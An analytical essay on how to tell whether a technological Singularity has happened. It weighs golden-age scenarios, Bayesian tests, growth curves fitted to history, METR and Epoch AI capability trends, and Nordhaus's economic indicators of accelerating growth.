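The molecular biologist Gunther Stent described the opposite combination, utopia without a Singularity, in *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress* (1969). According to side-by-side reviews by two Caltech professors, Dickerson and Delbruck, Stent believed that progress depends on a "will to power", the desire to control the outside world, which people acquire by growing up in insecure conditions. Progress makes life more secure, so each generation passes on less of this desire to its children, until progress stops. Stent took the beats and hippies of his day as early signs, and called his last chapter "The Road to Polynesia". He expected that most people would live free from toil and grief, while the few remaining strivers kept the economy running.

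Stent expected science to wind down as well. Once people had conquered hunger, cold and disease, further research would be less and less useful. He thought chemistry and biology would soon have no deep problems left. Physics had no natural end, but experiments were becoming too expensive, and it was less and less clear what physicists were trying to find out. Mathematics had no end either, but the human brain might not be able to solve its future problems.

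A better brain would remove that last obstacle. According to Vinge, Stent explicitly said that transhuman intelligence would be enough to upset his forecast. Stent's golden age therefore depends on there being no Singularity.

Stent's forecast has not done well. He announced that biology's deep problems were running out before biologists had sequenced a genome or edited a gene. Dickerson objected that Stent had overlooked the last comparable revolution, the invention of farming. Farming also freed people from a daily struggle to survive, but most of them did not become idle. Their surplus food supported full-time artisans, and later writing and cities. Kirkus Reviews (1969) found the book's arguments "provocative but not conclusive". It is also debatable whether Stent's world is a utopia. Dickerson says that Stent used the name "Golden Age" ironically, and Delbruck mentions "a great deal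 of synthetic happiness". Still, ending hunger, cold and disease would solve much of any dated list of problems.

In 1993 Vinge imagined a future without a Singularity, in which computer hardware stopped improving because nobody could automate its design. People would have very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". They would probably regard this as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress. This could produce the "glut of technical riches" that Vinge expected if superhuman minds never came. Nobody would properly absorb those riches, so they might not amount to utopia, but they could end many shortages.

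Vinge (2007), in the talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, supposed that programmers never learn to write the software a Singularity would require, though he still considered the Singularity the most likely future short of catastrophe. In his Golden Age scenario, the population shrinks peacefully until everyone can have a high standard of living, and civilisation then lasts for tens of thousands of years. Vinge compared this to Stent's vision, but his thinkers, unlike Stent's, would have plenty to do. Technology had been moving so fast that people were missing more and more important insights, and they would now have thousands of years to catch up. Vinge also hoped that people would live much longer, since someone who expects to be alive in 500 years has a reason to plan that far ahead.

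He feared that a different future without a Singularity, the "Wheel of Time", was much more plausible. In it, disasters repeatedly bring civilisation down and survivors rebuild it. In another scenario, great powers return to threatening each other with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Both belong in the table's last cell, with neither a Singularity nor a utopia, as does all of history up to at least the past few years.

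### What a pass or a fail is worth

We can use the four cells to quantify the test. If serious problems were certain to remain whether or not a Singularity had occurred, seeing them would again have a likelihood ratio of 1.

Suppose that 5 percent of Singularities would end all problems, and that nothing else could. Problems would remain in 95 percent of worlds with a Singularity and in every world without one, so the likelihood ratio for seeing problems is 0.95.

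Someone who started at even odds, 1 to 1, moves to 0.95 to 1, so her probability that a Singularity has occurred falls from 50 percent to 0.95/1.95, or about 48.7 percent. If she instead found that every problem had been solved, she could be certain that a Singularity had occurred, because we have assumed that nothing else could solve them all.

Stent's and Vinge's golden ages are reasons to doubt that assumption. The next table keeps the 5 percent and the even starting odds but varies the chance that a world without a Singularity would become a utopia anyway.

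| Chance of utopia without a Singularity | Probability of a Singularity after a pass | Probability of a Singularity after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 48.7% |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 48.7% |
| 1% | 83.3% | 49.0% |
| 5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

We could learn a great deal from a pass, unless utopia is about as likely without a Singularity as with one. In every row, we learn almost nothing from a fail, because we should have expected it anyway. In the first row, the chance of a pass is half of 5 percent, or 1 in 40, so the chance of a fail is 39 in 40, and seeing one cannot change anyone's mind much.

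Failing the test is strong evidence against a Singularity only if Singularities nearly always end the problems, and do so quickly. If 90 percent of Singularities would have ended them by now, and nothing else could have, the likelihood ratio for a fail is 0.1. Someone who started at even odds should then lower their probability that a Singularity has occurred to about 9 percent.

### Marcus and the missing abundance

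Some enthusiasts do talk as if abundance were that reliable. In his July 2026 reply to Musk and Altman, Marcus wrote that we "certainly haven't reached the age of abundance" that Musk and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis "keep insisting is a natural consequence of AI". As a general test for a Singularity, this has the weakness just described. But Marcus was answering particular people, and his argument is valid against anyone who says both that the Singularity is here and that abundance promptly follows, because they have to give up one of the two claims.

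Marcus apparently doesn't believe the second claim, and he doesn't need to. He writes of a future superintelligence, "Maybe it will help lower prices; maybe it won't."

The argument is weaker against the two men he names, because they put abundance later than the Singularity. In a January 2026 conversation with Musk, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, Diamandis said that "we are living through the singularity" but expected abundance "in the long run". Musk predicted "universal high income and social unrest", so he expects trouble even with abundance. He later told *The Economist* that money would be irrelevant by 2036, according to Lichtenberg. If Musk is right about the date, people should still have needed money in July 2026. If abundance is still missing in 2036, that will count heavily against him. Even then, a believer could blame politicians by citing Khosla's amendment, that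 money will stop mattering "only if the politics permits this great abundance".

Marcus's point about jobs is better evidence, because it concerns what machines can do rather than how well people live. He describes a "Klarna Effect", in which employers boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hire people again. If affordable machines could surpass everyone at every kind of intellectual work, employers would have little reason to go back to hiring people.

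An Associated Press story published by KSL (2026) reports that Klarna, a Swedish payments company, resumed recruiting customer service staff in 2025 after its chief executive admitted that relying on a chatbot to cut costs had gone too far. In June 2026 Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control fell short. Hiring managers told the recruitment firm Robert Half that AI had needed more human oversight than they expected and could not replace what experienced staff knew about the organisation. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) cites the research firm Forrester, which says that 55 percent of employers regret cutting jobs for AI. Forrester expects employers to reverse half of those layoffs, but by hiring offshore or at lower wages.

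How much this lowers the odds depends on what someone means by a Singularity. It is a problem for anyone who says machines already outdo people at everything, but much less of one for Altman, who expects a gradual transition in which people keep working for some time. The evidence is also patchy. The Associated Press says it is unclear how common the reversals are, and that companies such as Microsoft and Barclays are still announcing AI-related job cuts. Marcus quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report on renewed hiring, but Financial News' *"We Need People to Work Alongside AI"... U.S. Companies Are Hiring Again* (2026) summarises the same report as saying firms want more people to meet growth targets as well as to make up for AI's limitations. And Klarna's change of course reflects what chatbots could do in 2025 or earlier.

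Marcus's conclusion doesn't depend on these two arguments, because he has others. He points out that people can still switch the systems off and have not merged with machines, and that AI still fails most of a list of ten tasks he helped to set. Each argument applies to a different definition of the Singularity, which is reasonable when the people announcing it haven't chosen one.

### Keeping the word for good outcomes

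A defender of the solved-problems test could reply that "Singularity" ought to be a term of approval. Singularity Utopia defines it as a colossal intelligence explosion "which creates utopia". On that definition, an intelligence explosion without utopia is not a Singularity, and the likelihood calculation is irrelevant. Some ordinary words also require a good result, such as "cure", which does not apply to a treatment that kills the patient, however powerful it was.

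If superhuman machines killed everyone, Singularity Utopia's definition would imply that no Singularity had happened, and we would need another word for the event. The definition would also make some clear warnings contradictory. *An audacious singularity analogy* (Wood, 2025) contrasts a future of "sustainable superabundance" with the horrors of "a negative technological singularity", and readers easily understand this. Even Kurzweil, who is as hopeful as anyone, calls the period "neither utopian nor dystopian" in the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (available from the Kurzweil Library).

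An older scientific use of the idea is also neutral about which outcome follows. Transpolitica quotes the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who compared a singular point to a watershed where an imperceptible nudge decides "into which of two valleys we shall descend".

People who want the word "Singularity" to express approval would have to agree on what to approve of. An essay on Singularity Weblog argues that the concept is not value-free and shouldn't be, but it rejects human happiness as the goal and says our species has a "transitory role" to complete. By that standard, a future in which humans gave way to something else might be a success, while Singularity Utopia would call it a failure. Both sides could agree on what had happened and still disagree about whether it was a Singularity.

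They would also have to wait to see how things turned out before they could use the word, which would make it useless to anyone who, like Wood, wants to act before superintelligent AI emerges.

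## Rates of change as a marker

One could test for a Singularity still under way by measuring the speed of change instead of its outcomes, as von Neumann's and Kurzweil's versions of the idea suggest. But technology has been speeding up for centuries, so fast change alone is about as likely without a Singularity as with one. A useful marker has to be a kind of acceleration that ordinary progress rarely produces.

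### Exponential growth and growth to infinity

Let x be any quantity that grows, such as population or computing power. A simple equation covers the main possibilities:

dx/dt = k x^p

Here dx/dt is how fast x is growing, k sets the overall pace, and the feedback exponent p describes how strongly the size of x affects its own growth. When p = 1, growth is proportional to size, as with compound interest, and the curve is exponential. Its doubling time is always about 0.69/k. With k = 0.05 a year, x doubles about every 14 years, whether it is one or a million. An exponential therefore has no special date, and it never reaches infinity.

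When p is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. The doubling times shrink by a constant fraction, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. If x starts at x0, it reaches infinity at

t* = x0^(1−p) / (k(p−1))

If x0 = 1, k = 0.05 and p = 1.5, then t* = 1/(0.05 × 0.5), or 40 years. The first doubling takes 11.7 years, the second 8.3 and the third 5.9, so each doubling takes about 29 percent less time than the one before.

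| Year | Exponential (p = 1) | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 30 | 4.48 | 16.0 |
| 39 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
| 40 | 7.39 | infinite |

At year 10, a quarter of the way to the year when the p = 1.5 curve becomes infinite, the two curves are only 8 percent apart. They are even harder to tell apart in practice because nobody knows k in advance. An exponential with k = 0.0575 also reaches 1.78 in year 10, and until then it stays within about 2 percent of the p = 1.5 curve, a smaller gap than the error in most historical statistics.

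Accelerating growth doesn't always reach infinity in finite time. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) gives the example dx/dt = k x ln x, where the growth rate rises with the logarithm of x. The doubling time keeps shrinking, but x stays finite at every date.

Kendiukhov's main model also shows how little a past trend may reveal. Human engineers improve AI exponentially until it is as good an engineer as they are. AI then takes over the work, and p jumps from 1 to 2. If people start out a hundred times ahead and AI doubles every 18 months, the exponential phase lasts ten years, and infinity follows about two years later. Someone with nine years of data would see a perfect exponential and no sign of what was coming. Kendiukhov hopes that a real handover would be gradual enough to bend the curve beforehand. (Whether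 p exceeds 1 in actual AI research is a question for the discussion of self-sustaining improvement.)

### Is the Singularity always near?

Charting an exponential curve can make an ordinary date look special. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium in 2006, Kevin Kelly pointed out that such a curve seems to shoot upwards at the right-hand edge of the chart, wherever that edge is. If something doubles every year, about half of the total rise on any ten-year chart comes in the last year. If the chart is extended by another ten years, the earlier steep rise looks flat. Kelly imagined Benjamin Franklin plotting the course of history in 1800 and finding that the Singularity was about to happen, as he would have at any other date.

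Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but replied that he had meant something like an event horizon, which is hard to see past, and never a point of infinity. He argued that smooth growth can eventually have explosive effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, and this time the same shape of curve changed the world.

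Kurzweil also objected, fairly, that people can extend a straight line into the future only when the chart's time axis is linear, and even then only if they have reason to think the growth will continue. Kelly had used a version of Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart that the blogger Kevin Drum had extended to the present. Its horizontal axis shows years before the present on a logarithmic scale, so equal steps lead from 1,000 years ago to 100, then to 10, then to 1. Today is infinitely many steps away, so a line drawn along that axis can never get past today and can't forecast anything.

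Kurzweil's defence works, but it mostly abandons rate of change as the marker. The growth rate was the same in both of his Internet examples, and only the number of people affected changed. On this account, we would recognise the Singularity by the height of the curve, and somebody would have to decide which height counts. Kelly's argument is also limited, because it applies only to exponentials. When p = 1.5, by contrast, the curve reaches infinity in year 40 no matter who draws the chart or when.

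A reader of Kelly's Substack newsletter later raised a different objection, that a phase transition is a change in the rules of a system and can happen while the underlying variable changes at a steady rate. If the air warms by a steady one degree an hour, the ice on a pond starts to melt when the air passes 0°C. Kelly agreed, and said he had conflated the transition with the explosion that was supposed to cause it. A steady trend is therefore weak evidence against Vinge's version of the Singularity, since a superhuman mind could arrive without any visible change in the trend. It is much stronger evidence against an intelligence explosion, which requires progress to become faster than the old trend.

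### Curves fitted to history

The most famous attempt to find a finite-time singularity in real data appeared in *Science* in 1960. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, took about two dozen estimates of the world's population over two thousand years and fitted this formula to them, where t is the year:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

It corresponds to a p of almost exactly 2. The formula gives an infinite population when the bracket reaches zero, which it did on Friday 13 November 2026. The actual population was then about 8.3 billion.

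| World population | Year reached | Formula for mid-year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1960 | 2.8 billion |
| 4 billion | 1974 | 3.6 billion |
| 5 billion | 1987 | 4.7 billion |
| 6 billion | 1999 | 6.8 billion |
| 7 billion | 2011 | 12 billion |
| 8 billion | 2022 | 42 billion |

A break in a growth rate can take decades to show up in the total. The formula predicted world population well for nearly forty years. The actual population was higher than predicted in 1974 and 1987, and the prediction for 1999 was only 13 percent too high. But the population's growth rate had already peaked at about 2.1 percent a year around 1970, as Johansen and Sornette (2001) note in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, and it has fallen since.

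The fit failed because it relied on a feedback loop that stopped. For most of history, more people meant more inventions, which let farmers feed more people, who had more children. In the twentieth century, people with more food and money began to have fewer children. The physicist Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, attributes this to rising living standards, which gave people things they would rather do than raise large families. He adds that only China, with a fifth of the world's people, imposed birth limits nationwide. In any case, the formula would have required population growth of 10 percent a year by 2017, more than human biology allows. A fitted curve describes a process only while its cause keeps operating, and the fit can't be used to predict when that will end.

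Johansen and Sornette repeated the exercise with population figures up to 1998, estimates of world output over the same period, and share prices going back to 1790. They found that all these series had grown faster than exponentially and were compatible with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They acknowledged that the data fixed the date only loosely. A direct fit had many almost equally good solutions, so they tested how well particular dates fit. For population, 2030, 2040 and 2050 all captured the recent acceleration. When they estimated the date from the data instead, they got 2078 for population and 2068 for the Dow Jones. To narrow the range, they added oscillations that get faster as the critical date approaches, which also gave the curve more freedom to follow the data.

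They took a mathematical singularity to signal a change of regime, not infinite people or infinite money, and they saw the slowdown in population growth after 1970 as a sign that the change had already begun. This may be right, but it makes the claim hard to test, because faster growth can be taken as evidence that a singularity is coming and slower growth as evidence that it has started.

The economist Robin Hanson also extrapolated from historical trends, but he did not project infinite growth. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) describes an economy with a slow mode, in which people's impatience limits investment, and a fast mode, in which only the world's wealth limits it. From trends since 1750, Hanson estimated that the world might reach the fast mode in about a century and a half. He doubted that any single technology could bring it sooner, because of bottlenecks.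 For example, if generating electricity cost almost nothing, consumers would still pay most of their bill, which is mainly for delivery.

In a 2000 paper, Hanson described all of economic history as a sequence of exponential modes. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Within each mode p is 1 and no date is special. Over a long enough span, a few such exponentials, each much steeper than the last, look very much like a single curve heading for infinity. Farming sped up growth by a factor of nearly 300 and industry by a factor of 60. Another jump in that range would make the economy double every three weeks to three months.

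Two or three earlier jumps are very few to generalise from, but Hanson's version gives a rate marker something definite to look for. The sign of a new era would be a change to a much shorter doubling time that then persists. (Whether economic statistics contain such a change is a question for the next section.)

### Milestones and goodness of fit

People can count population, but Kurzweil's "Countdown" chart, which plots the gaps between major events since the beginning of life, depends on someone's judgment of which events were major. Modis, who had gathered the data for a similar chart central to Kurzweil's book, became one of the book's sharpest critics.

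He had pooled 302 turning points from fifteen lists and found that they clustered into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. He acknowledged that the data were poor. Only twelve of the lists were independent. One had no dates until he supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. Some of the material came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

The choice of events can also create the apparent acceleration. People remember recent events better than distant ones, so any list of important events will be crowded towards the end. Someone told Modis that he should have included Facebook, which was "just as important as the Internet". Modis wondered whether anybody will have heard of Facebook in a thousand years. He thought this bias alone could explain the whole pattern.

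Modis's second complaint is that Kurzweil judged how well a curve fitted by correlation, which measures whether two things rise together in a straight-line relationship. An almost flat straight line and an almost vertical one correlate perfectly, even though either would describe the other very badly. Using Kurzweil's example of American output, Modis instead measured how far the data lay from each candidate curve. By that measure, an S-curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, did about three times better than the exponential.

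He also calculated that if the pattern in the milestone data continued, each gap would be roughly half the previous one, so infinitely many milestones would fit into a finite period, just like the doublings when p exceeds 1. The next milestones would come in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 there would be one every six days, and less than a year later, infinite change. ChatGPT was released in 2022, but nothing comparable followed within a week.

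Modis preferred S-curves for everything, but his own record shows that they are no safer. In the example above, an S-curve with k = 0.05 and a ceiling of 20 reaches 1.60 in year 10, while the exponential reaches 1.65, so early data can't be used to detect a ceiling any better than an infinity. Modis calculated that the two shapes become clearly different only when growth has reached about 13 percent of its ceiling. He believed computer chips were near that point in 2012 and transistor counts would grow less than eightfold before levelling off. The Intel processor he used as his latest example had about 3 billion transistors. By 2022 Apple was selling a processor with 114 billion, although it was made of two joined chips.

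### The length of tasks that AI can do

The most closely watched rates in 2026 measure AI itself. METR, a nonprofit, tests AI models on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines the resulting "50% time horizon" as the human completion time of tasks that an AI solves with 50 percent probability. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, though the model itself may need only minutes.

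METR (2026) reports that in its first dataset, from March 2025, the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, the update's main results are that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows 10-fold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the earlier rate.

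The trend has steepened since the early years, but most of the change seems to have come in one step. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates a 40 percent acceleration in METR's series to October 2024. Press accounts already gave a doubling time of about four months before the November update, and the update's figure of 3.6 months is 10 percent shorter. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that treating the human completion times differently can change the doubling time by nearly that much.

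Since the step in 2024, task length has grown very fast, but much like an ordinary exponential rather than as it would with p well above 1. In early 2025, METR put the best horizon at about an hour. Going from there to a 40-hour working week takes more than five doublings. With p = 1.5, five doublings would have cut the doubling time from four months to about three weeks. The doubling time has not shortened nearly that much.

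Weaknesses in the measurements affect the length of the horizons more than their rate of growth. ErnestScribbler found that a plausible error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short while hardly changing the doubling time. METR reported in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

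Fithian found another problem after analysing 228 tasks and 26 AI models. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take people 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024. If anything, this made progress in those years look too fast, so it can't explain why the trend steepened afterwards.

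It is less clear how far the trend applies outside the test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates with data OpenAI and Google released on their internal AI use. At a stricter standard of 80 percent success, the horizons on real work were 33 times shorter at OpenAI and 41 times shorter at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar gap in METR's own update, in which staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none useful. Fast exponential progress on tasks with checkable answers can coexist with much slower progress on everything else.

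### Epoch's capability index

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that were tested on several of them. As Globaia explains, the scale is arbitrary. Epoch gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, and places every other model relative to those two, so only the gaps between scores are meaningful.

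According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year after that, nearly twice as fast. The change came at about the time developers began to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The earlier rate depends partly on scores from before 2023, which Epoch warns are very uncertain. In a separate analysis that starts with the first reasoning models in September 2024, Epoch found a linear trend of 14 points a year for those models, more than twice the 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

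Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. If we extend the trend of 14 points a year from the first reasoning models' scores, we get 167 to 169 for that date, so Fable 5.2 is four to six months ahead of the trend. Bogaart and colleagues caution that the score is "just one data point".

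There may be a second break at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company, including scores on an internal version of Epoch's index. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the main finding, which is that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as over the previous twelve months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and a baseline that goes back to March 2024. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the conclusion rests on the published scores.

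Those scores can be read in more than one way. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different trend lines and found that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits well. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running comment thread by the blogger nostalgebraist, suggests a simpler explanation, that the second break may be the first one arriving late at another company. OpenAI's pace of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning, while Anthropic's did not rise until late 2025. On this account, each company's pace doubled once, and the industry's has not quadrupled. METR thinks that AI's help with research is the larger cause. Growing help from AI should keep bending the line upwards, whereas a late arrival would leave Anthropic on a new straight line.

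### What would count as a break

Whether change appears to be speeding up depends on which quantity is measured. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. Someone tracking computing power would have reported a slowdown in the same period that Epoch's index sped up. Epoch AI also tested four measures of capability for acceleration, and Tech Jacks Solutions notes that one of them did not speed up.

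If people check enough data series, someone will probably find a break in a trend by chance. If twenty people each test an unrelated trend, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of them will report a break that isn't real. To avoid this, people have to name the quantity they will test before they see the data.

Rates of change need a baseline. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, supplies an unusually good one. He found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, and compared this with the prices of electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing, none of which ever fell so fast. This is good evidence that AI is improving faster than any of those technologies did. But a steady 13-fold annual fall is still exponential, and no date on an exponential curve is special,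 so the fall would not show that a transition has occurred.

The last requirement is a test that compares rival curves, because a straight line, a line with one bend and a curve with p above 1 may each seem to fit the data. The exponent p is a poor thing to test on an index like Epoch's, whose units are arbitrary. Stretching the upper part of the scale could turn a straight line into an exponential. A sudden change of slope is more robust, because it stays at the same date under any smooth change of units. The 2024 change of slope passes this test on both METR's and Epoch's measures. However, it has a known technical cause, and ordinary progress should also produce one such change now and then, so its likelihood ratio can't be far above 1. An intelligence explosion should produce further changes of slope, or a continuous bend, without people having to invent another technique.

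Anyone using the marker could write down a forecast now. If Epoch's index returns to its trend line of 14 points a year, the best score in November 2027 will be about 182. If the pace has really doubled and the index climbs 28 points from Fable 5.2's 174, the best score will be about 202.

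## Economic indicators

If the world economy entered a new era with a much shorter doubling time, as Hanson thought it might, economic statistics should eventually show the change. Economists have looked for it, and for smaller shifts that should come before it.

The most thorough attempt at an economic test is *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. He defines a Singularity as a boundary in the progress of information technology after which economic growth rises rapidly. His threshold is growth of 20 percent a year, which doubles an economy in less than four years. No large economy has sustained growth close to that rate. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a 2021 Coefficient Giving report by Tom Davidson, notes that China's economy grew by an average of 9.5 percent a year between 1979 and 2018, and China did so by catching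 up with richer countries.

### Why faster computers are not enough

The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, but economic growth did not take off. Nordhaus explains that people also need goods that aren't information, such as food, and that making almost anything takes labour, energy and materials as well as information. The effect of cheaper computation on growth therefore depends on how easily information can replace those other inputs.

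Economists measure how easily firms can substitute computing for labour with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose computing becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity is 2, firms use about 20 percent more computing per worker, so computing's share of their costs rises. If the elasticity is 0.5, they use only about 5 percent more, and computing's share falls. If it is 1, the shares stay the same.

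A standard formula shows how much depends on this number. Let K be information capital (computers, software and the like), L labour and σ the elasticity, and give the two inputs equal weight:

Y = (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = √(KL). If information capital K and labour L both start at 1, output Y is also 1. Labour then stays fixed while information capital grows.

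| Elasticity (σ) | Output when K = 100 | Output when K = 10,000 | Capital's share of income when K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| 1.25 | 16.7 | 652 | 72% |
| 2 | 30.3 | 2,550 | 91% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in information capital doubles output, and another hundredfold increase adds almost nothing. Labour becomes the bottleneck, and computing is so plentiful that its owners earn only 1 percent of all income. With an elasticity of 2, the first hundredfold increase raises output about 30-fold, and capital takes nearly all the income.

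There is also a feedback effect, because an economy can use its extra output to make more computers. When the elasticity stays above 1, capital eventually does almost all the work, and output becomes roughly proportional to capital. Nordhaus shows that growth is then

growth rate = h + s × (Y/K)

where h is the yearly rate of improvement in information technology and s is the fraction of output that people invest. Output per unit of capital, Y/K, itself rises at the rate h, so growth keeps getting faster. If h is 10 percent and the second term starts at 5 percent, the economy grows at 15 percent a year at first, 24 percent ten years later, 47 percent after twenty years and 110 percent after thirty. Output is still finite at every date, and Kendiukhov points out that Nordhaus's tests do not separate this kind of growth from the kind that reaches infinity in finite time.

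Nordhaus also simulated the whole path, with fixed labour, 10 percent yearly improvement and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. As Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* notes, the rate of innovation never changes in this model. Growth accelerates only because the economy shifts towards its fastest-improving input and makes more of it. This differs from Good's intelligence explosion, in which the machines get better at designing machines.

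The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, but he expected productivity to keep rising without accelerating much. Nordhaus thinks it unlikely that both predictions are right. Machines that can do everything people do are very good substitutes for people, so the elasticity of substitution between the two is well above 1.

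In the simulation, workers' share of income heads towards zero, but total income grows so fast that by year 80 wages are rising by 200 percent a year. This result assumes that all workers are alike. If machines can perfectly replace one group, that group's wages fall along with the price of machines. Nordhaus's example is the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, people prized for adding long columns of figures quickly. Once offices had mechanical calculators, they no longer needed to hire such people.

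### What people buy

Growth could also speed up because of changes in what people buy. If people spent a growing share of their money on goods that technology improves quickly, the economy's average growth would rise. Nordhaus calls this "growth euphoria". William Baumol worried about the reverse, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. As technology makes some goods cheap, people may spend a growing share of their money on things that technology hardly improves, such as live music or nursing, and average growth slows.

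To find out which was happening, he used US data since 1929 on 89 categories of consumer spending. He compared the change in each category's relative price with the change in spending on it. Under growth euphoria, spending should rise most where prices fall most, so the regression coefficient should be negative.

The coefficient was mostly positive. In the 2015 draft it was 0.44 for 1929 to 2012, a period for which only 48 categories had data, and 0.19 when Nordhaus pooled several shorter periods. A coefficient of 0.19 means that when a category's relative price falls by 10 percent, spending on it falls by about 2 percent, because people buy more of the cheaper good but not enough to make up for the lower price. Between 1990 and 2013 the coefficient was −0.17, which points towards euphoria but was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

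The evidence from information technology was also inconclusive. Internet access took a rapidly growing share of spending as its price fell. The price of video equipment fell twice as fast, at 11 percent a year, but its share of spending shrank.

In a group of well-measured industries, shifts in spending reduced growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year overall, and most of that came from petrol. Even if the shifts had raised growth, this would matter little for a Singularity, because elastic demand can at most raise the whole economy's growth to that of its fastest-improving sector, where it stays. Only substitution in production makes growth accelerate without limit.

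### Six tests of production

The published article and the 2017 revision have the same six tests for production. The results below come from the revision. The 2015 draft tested capital-goods prices and wages instead of the elasticity and mismeasurement. It also counted the demand-side regression, which is why Davidson describes seven tests.

| Sign of an approaching Singularity | Result | When growth might pass 20% a year |
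|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and capital above 1 | Ambiguous | |
| Productivity growth speeding up | Negative | |
| Capital's share of income rising | Positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Negative | |
| Information's share of all capital rising | Positive | More than 100 years away |
| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | Negative | |

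The elasticity of substitution matters most, but it is also what economists know least well. Nordhaus concluded from earlier studies and recent data that the elasticity between labour and capital is close to 1, and that nobody can reliably say whether it is above or below 1. The elasticity between information capital and all other inputs seemed to be above 1, although for equipment alone it may have dropped below 1 since 2000.

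One indicator is growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. In the United States it peaked in the 1950s, slowed sharply after 1970, and averaged 1.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2014. The lack of acceleration counts against a Singularity driven by rising productivity, though an acceleration would have been only weak evidence for one, since productivity can speed up for other reasons.

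Capital's share of US income gave a positive result, having risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, to roughly 40 percent. In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share passes 80 percent. At the recent pace, the share would take about 85 years to reach that level, which puts the date at 2100. Nordhaus calls this kind of projection "clearly a primitive exercise", and some economists suspect that much of the rise came from housing or errors in the data.

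Capital as a whole grew more slowly than output. According to the 2015 draft, the ratio of capital to output fell by 0.5 percent a year from 1960 to 1990, by 1.2 percent a year in the 1990s and by 0.2 percent a year from 2000 to 2012. Software grew faster than output, but the gap between their growth rates narrowed from 18 percent a year before 1990 to 3 percent after 2000.

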